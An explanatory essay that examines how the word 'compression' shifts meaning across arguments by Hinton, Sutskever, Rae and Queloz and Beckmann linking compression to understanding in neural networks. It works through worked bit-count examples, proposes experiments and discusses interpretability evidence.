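"Compress" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it means using few parameters, which a network can do by packing unrelated items into the same weights. In step 4 it means using fewer bits by describing several things together.

Step 4 describes a real saving. Suppose it takes 300 bits to describe how a process feeds itself, and another 100 bits for the details of each example. Two examples take 800 bits if the network stores them separately and 500 if they share the general description. Ten examples take 4,000 bits separately and 1,300 together. A network that stored its knowledge in close to the fewest possible bits would contain many such shared descriptions. Steps 1 to 3 have to establish that GPT-4 is under enough pressure to store its knowledge that way.

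### How much fits in a trillion parameters

A trillion parameters would hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. This is an extrapolation, because their networks were far smaller than GPT-4.

In the same interview, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits. At that rate, a trillion parameters can store 36 billion unrelated sentences. Divided among a thousand people, that is 36 million each, or one new sentence a minute, day and night, for 68 years. Few people can have learned that many facts. So a model might hold a thousand times as much verbal knowledge as a person without encoding any analogies.

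The comparison with the brain doesn't change this. It suggests that a brain uses more connections than a model does for each fact it can put into words, which is unsurprising if the brain also uses them to see and move.

Hinton's argument is stronger if we compare the model with its training text instead of a person. The 15 trillion tokens that Morris and colleagues mention take up about 60 terabytes. If a model could encode all that text at 8.3% of its original size, as Chinchilla did with Wikipedia, the data code would still take up about 5 terabytes, or 11 times what a trillion parameters can hold. This estimate combines figures from different models and different kinds of text, so the true ratio could easily be half or twice as large. But the gap is wide enough that a trillion-parameter model couldn't store such a collection word for word.

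A model in that position can still leave things out and pack the rest more densely. It could drop most of what its training text contains about compost. Even if it shares thousands of general descriptions, the argument doesn't show that the description of chain reactions is among them, since that one saves a few hundred or a few thousand bits out of 3.6 trillion.

Hinton also told GPT-4 in his question that the two things were alike. A model that had stored them separately could have compared them when asked. That would be impressive, but it would not show that the model had used the analogy to save space. The comparison might also have been in the training text.

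### Testing the analogy directly

Researchers could look inside the model for a feature that responds to compost heaps, atom bombs and other chain reactions, such as epidemics or bank runs, but not to hot or explosive things in general. Templeton and colleagues found features about as abstract as this in Claude 3 Sonnet. If the model got worse at explaining how all these processes speed up when the feature was weakened, but could still list what goes into compost, that would be evidence that it uses one representation for all of them.

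A second test would measure the saving in bits. Researchers could invent a chain reaction, write descriptions of it, and count how many bits the model needs to encode them. They would then train one copy of the model on a text about another invented chain reaction, and a second copy on an equally long text about an invented process that doesn't feed itself. If the first copy then needed fewer bits than the second to encode the original descriptions, it would have carried something over from one chain reaction to the other. The texts would have to use different vocabulary, because shared words might otherwise explain the saving.

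Neither test would show that a shortage of parameters was the cause. To show that, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same text and find that the shared feature weakened as the number of parameters increased.

The strongest repair is to leave out the trillion connections. Hinton comes close to this in another interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, where he uses the same example but says only that models look for common structure because encoding things with it is more efficient. The repaired argument would be that training tends to produce networks with short total descriptions, that shared ideas shorten a description, and that trained networks therefore probably contain many shared ideas. "Compression" then means the same thing throughout. The first premise needs evidence, and DeMoss and colleagues provide some for small networks by measuring files that shrank during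 grokking. The conclusion is weaker than Hinton's because it doesn't identify any particular analogy.

### Sutskever's two datasets

In the Sana interview, just before the compost heap, Hinton gives a separate argument that doesn't mention storage. If someone asks a model a question, the next word it has to predict is the first word of the answer, and Hinton thinks it can't do that well without understanding the question. Sutskever developed this kind of argument furthest, in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports. He wanted to explain why a network that trains only to predict raw data, with nobody labelling the right answers, gets better at other tasks too. His steps were roughly these:

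1. Every predictor can serve as a compressor, and every compressor as a predictor.
2. A good compressor that receives two datasets together uses patterns in one to shorten the other.
3. The ideal compressor finds the shortest program that outputs the data, so it misses no pattern that any other compressor could use.
4. Training a neural network is a search through small programs, and larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor.
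5. So a large network that learns to predict raw data will extract whatever in it can help with a later task.

The saving in step 2 is easy to measure:

shared structure = C(X) + C(Y) − C(X and Y together)

C(X) is the compressed size of dataset X. Suppose an English book compresses to 300 kilobytes, its French translation to 320, and the two together to 480. Compressing them together saves 140 kilobytes because the compressor uses what the books have in common.

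The length of the shortest program that outputs X is called its Kolmogorov complexity, K(X). Step 3 rests on this inequality:

K(X) ≤ C(X) + the length of the program for C + a constant

A compressed file and the program that unpacks it together make up one program that outputs the original data. If a compressor reduces a dataset to 300 megabytes and the unpacking program takes up 0.1 megabytes, the shortest program that outputs the dataset can't be much longer than 300.1 megabytes. No computer can find the shortest program in general, so it serves only as an ideal.

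The guarantee is also comparative. Sutskever described it as having no regrets, because someone with the ideal compressor would know that nobody else could have got much more out of the raw data. This would be true even if the data were random noise, with nothing to extract.

### Where Sutskever's argument drops the model

The Kolmogorov complexity in step 3 is a total length, because the program has to contain everything needed to rebuild the data, including any model it uses. But in step 4, training reduces the log loss, which is only the data code length. Sutskever mentioned in the talk that the parameters have to be compressed too, but then left out their length when he argued that bigger networks approximate the ideal better.

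Larger models often have a longer total description under a two-part code. *A compression perspective on curriculum learning* describes this as an apparent contradiction, since larger models often work better in practice.

Prequential coding can avoid this problem because Alice never sends the weights. If "compression" means the length of a prequential code, including the short program that sets up and trains the network, a larger network can be the better compressor in steps 2, 3 and 4. Qiu and colleagues' finding that larger networks can have shorter descriptions at the same loss also supports this response. The argument still assumes that training comes close to the ideal compressor, and nobody knows how close it comes. Sutskever acknowledged that the argument still needs a lot of hand-waving.

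This version of the argument doesn't depend on scarce parameters. If Hinton's model had 100 trillion parameters instead of one trillion, it would have much less need to save space, but training would push it just as strongly to predict the next token, and it could learn more elaborate programs for doing so. The experiments with small networks fit this version better than the argument from scarcity, since several networks learned rules with plenty of parameters to spare.

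Sutskever's main evidence was a 2020 OpenAI experiment that applied next-token prediction to images. The networks received each picture as a sequence of pixels and learned to predict the next one. The researchers then trained a simple linear classifier to name the object in a picture from the network's activations. Classification was more accurate with networks that predicted pixels better. On ImageNet, this method came close to the best rival methods but did not match them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy reached 99%, but only after the researchers trained the whole network further on labelled pictures.

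A simple linear classifier can identify object categories from the representations of a model trained to predict pixels, even though the training included no object names. This is good evidence that prediction can produce useful abstractions, but it doesn't show that the abstractions came from approximating the shortest program. Sutskever pointed out that his theory doesn't explain why a linear classifier is enough to identify the categories.

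Step 2 also has a limit. If both datasets contain the same list of 10,000 random telephone numbers, compressing them together saves up to 232,500 bits, because the compressor can replace the second copy with a reference to the first. It has then found shared structure in Sutskever's sense without finding any rule behind the numbers.

### Rae's larger compressors

Jack Rae, then a team leader at OpenAI, gave a talk called "Compression for AGI" in February 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. According to the abstract, which Fu (2023) circulated in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, the argument has two main premises, and the title suggests the conclusion:

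1. Larger language models, with up to hundreds of billions of parameters, are state-of-the-art lossless compressors.
2. Models that compress their data better learn more fundamental and general capabilities from it.
3. So better compression leads towards AGI.

The first premise must be about compressing data, because a model with hundreds of billions of parameters doesn't use few of them. Whether the premise is true depends on how the model's size is counted. It fails under the Hutter Prize's rules, which add the model's size to that of the compressed data, but it holds if the model's size is ignored, or if Alice and Bob train identical networks as the data arrive, so that the model never has to be sent.

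On that reading, "compression" can mean the same thing in both premises. The weak point is the phrase "fundamental and general" in the second premise. Huang and colleagues found that bits per character correlates with benchmark scores, which supports the claim that better compressors are more capable. But they didn't test whether the capabilities came from general rules or from more stored facts.

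CompressARC (Gu, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect. It attempts puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. For each puzzle, CompressARC starts with an untrained network of 76,000 parameters and trains it only on that puzzle, with the answer removed, by looking for the puzzle's shortest description. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles this way.

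The network hadn't seen any earlier puzzles, so it can't have learned the answers from them. A shortage of parameters can't explain the result either. The largest grid the test allows has 900 cells in ten possible colours, which takes about 3,000 bits to store. At 16 bits each, the network's 76,000 parameters take up as much space as about 400 such grids. The pressure to compress came from counting bits of description. However, the method solved only 20% of the puzzles, and some of its success may come from knowledge that its designers built into the architecture.

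### Does good prediction require a shared rule?

Hinton contrasts language models with old-fashioned autocomplete, which stored triples of words and counted how often each word had followed a given pair. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 125 trillion possible triples and about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word contexts. Most long passages in new text have therefore never occurred before, so a model that predicts them well must use some kind of regularity that different contexts share.

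But those regularities may be much shallower than the process that produced the data. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a daily weather report that states for each of 24 hours whether it rained. Without a model, it takes 24 bits. Suppose that one cold front arrives every day and brings exactly six hours of rain, all before midnight. Three people might encode the report like this:

| What the sender knows | Bits per day |
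|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| The weather usually stays the same from one hour to the next | about 10 |
| Each front brings six hours of rain | about 4 |

The third sender needs to specify only in which of 19 possible hours the rain began, but may know nothing about what causes a front. The second sender doesn't even know that fronts exist, but still saves about 70% as much as the third.

Sutskever's best-known example is a detective story. To predict the culprit's name, he argues, a model must have grasped the particular facts, lies and motives in the plot. That seems right, at least if the culprit isn't obvious from the conventions of the genre. But knowing the name reduces the code length very little. A novel of 100,000 tokens takes about 266,000 bits at Chinchilla's rate for Wikipedia. With six equally likely suspects, knowing the culprit saves log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, which is a thousandth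 of one per cent of the total. If it also saves another 1,000 bits by making the final chapter easier to predict, the file gets 0.4% shorter.

A model could therefore compress novels very well without solving any of the crimes. Sutskever's claim is most convincing for a perfect predictor, which would have to save even those 2.6 bits. Real models aren't perfect, and a good average doesn't show which bits they have saved. Testing the claim means checking their predictions for the culprit's name in new stories where guessing from genre would give the wrong answer.

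Sutskever said in a later interview (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is compatible with his argument about the ideal compressor, but it suggests that models at the time were still some way from that ideal.

A very good rule can also save only a little space. In the Sana interview, Hinton describes training a network to recognise handwritten digits after making half the training labels wrong. Each image kept the same wrong label throughout, so the network couldn't average the mistakes away, but its error rate still fell to 5% or less. If the wrong labels were evenly spread over the other nine digits, even a perfect recogniser would need about 2.6 bits to encode each training label, compared with 3.3 bits without a model. So a network that had learned to recognise almost every digit could shorten the list of labels by only about 22%, because the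 rest is noise that no rule could predict.

### When one word covers every meaning

The changes of meaning are easiest to see where a writer moves quickly between results. *How to Compress AI Timelines*, an online essay, makes these points within a few sentences:

1. The training objective of a language model turned out to be a compression score.
2. AI companies are therefore running a giant Hutter Prize.
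3. If intelligence is compression, the insides of the models should be under pressure.
4. Superposition shows that they are, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is a sign of "a mind running out of room".

Step 1 is about the length of the encoded data. The Hutter Prize in step 2 scores the combined size of the encoded data and the program, but the training objective leaves out the program's size. Steps 3 and 4 are about a shortage of dimensions. A network can have a low log loss with or without that shortage, so step 4 doesn't follow from step 1.

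The evidence on width even suggests the opposite. Liu, Liu and Gore found that wider language models had less overlap between features and also lower loss, which means they compressed text better.

The crowded neuron in the essay's example responds to academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. These have no obvious idea in common, so the neuron looks like a case of packing, while Hinton's compost heap and bomb would be a case of sharing. Someone who calls both "compression" could take the neuron as evidence for the analogy, although it shows only that unrelated things can use the same neuron. The essay's argument would be better if it dropped the link to training loss and said that superposition lets networks represent more features than they have dimensions. That claim is well supported, but it isn't an argument about intelligence.

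The slogan "Compression is intelligence", also the title of a 2026 series by Grant Sanderson, could refer to any of the four quantities. If it means a short data code, gzip is slightly intelligent. If it means few parameters, Boué's formula, which has one adjustable number, is among the most intelligent models. If it means a short model description, a program that does nothing is more intelligent than Chinchilla. Total description length is the most defensible reading, because finding a pattern lowers the total only if the pattern saves more bits than it takes to describe. However, storing recurring telephone numbers can also lower the total.

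### Compression as a shadow

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin gives the slogan its strongest form, quoted by Queloz and Beckmann, "understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" They credit the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld with explicitly bringing the idea into the philosophy of understanding in 2018. On Wilkenfeld's account, people understand something to the extent that they have a representation, and a process for using it, that generate useful information about the thing from a shorter description.

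Both identify understanding with a kind of compression, but Wilkenfeld also requires the compressed information to be useful. The stenographer's version of Brahe's catalogue might not meet this requirement for someone who wants to know about planets, though it could for someone who studies astronomical notation.

Queloz and Beckmann reject the identity. On their view, to understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts are connected. The model makes the subject more predictable, and whatever someone can predict they don't need to store. Their argument runs in this order:

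1. Someone who understands a subject has a model of its structure.
2. Such a model makes new observations less surprising.
3. Less surprising observations take fewer bits to describe.
4. So understanding makes compression possible.

Compression doesn't imply comprehension, because a short description could have come from some other structure. The paper therefore calls compression the "representational shadow" of comprehension. It also calls compression "promiscuous", meaning that very different structures can compress the same data. The stenographer's shorthand would work on other texts with the same notation, while Kepler's laws work on other planets. On this view, which structure a system used matters more than whether it compressed the data.

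For language models, the obvious contrast is between the structure of text and the structure of the world, but Queloz and Beckmann see some value in capturing the structure of text. A system that has captured English grammar has found something much deeper than a table of common word sequences, even though grammar is a fact about language.

Their distinction between data compression and model compression also produces a map of four kinds of understanding:

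| | Weak prediction | Strong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | Schematic, such as a historian's account of why wars start | Elegant, such as Newton's laws |
| Complex model | Nascent, such as Brahe's records | Opaque, such as neural networks and large climate models |

Queloz and Beckmann attribute the preference for simple models partly to the limits of human memory and partly to social needs. People need to teach what they understand, and to show that they understand it so that others can decide whether to trust them. A few clear principles help with both. Training a neural network only to predict accurately doesn't require it to be explainable, so they expect "opaque understanding", which allows good predictions but is too complex to communicate.

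This usefully corrects the idea that a system that compresses well must have found something like Newton's laws. But "simple" has two meanings here. L(M) is a number of bits, whereas showing and teaching require a model that people can follow. One of Queloz and Beckmann's own examples shows the difference. Logicians can replace the usual connectives, such as "and", "or" and "if", with one called the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". All of propositional logic then follows from one axiom, but the statement "A if and only if B", which takes three symbols in ordinary notation, takes 23 with the stroke, not counting brackets.

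Queloz and Beckmann think this saving isn't worthwhile, because the shorter dictionary makes everyday reasoning longer. They add that the reduction is a real discovery for someone who studies logic itself. The example also shows that a model can be both short and hard to read. The same could be true of a neural network. Qiu and colleagues' larger networks had shorter descriptions than smaller ones at the same loss, but nothing suggests that people would find them easier to follow. An opaque network may therefore have a small L(M), and we can't tell whether it does from its parameter count.

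Their definition has a further difficulty. It says that a system understands a subject if and only if its model of the subject's structure helps to predict and compress the data. Their compression test counts the model's size, so Chinchilla fails on a gigabyte of Wikipedia but would pass on a few hundred gigabytes of similar text, even though its grasp of English is the same in both cases. They could reply that the relevant data include everything the model might meet in future, so its fixed size hardly matters. That seems reasonable, but the test then depends almost entirely on prediction, and a large store of separate facts could pass it too. Their requirement that the model capture the subject's structure has to exclude such a store, and counting bits can't establish whether a model meets that requirement.

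### Compact circuits

Beckmann and Queloz had faced that problem a year earlier in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, where they used compact circuits as evidence of understanding. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular calculation. One of their examples was Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113.

"Compact" here describes yet another thing, since the circuit is small but the network around it isn't.

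This is better evidence of a shared rule than a short data code or a low parameter count, because it identifies the calculation and lets researchers test what happens when they remove or alter it. It also fits the later view that compression is a by-product of structure, since Nanda and colleagues found the structure first and the saving in bits followed from it. Nobody has yet found the circuits for most of what large language models do, so anyone who argues from their compression still has to infer the structure.
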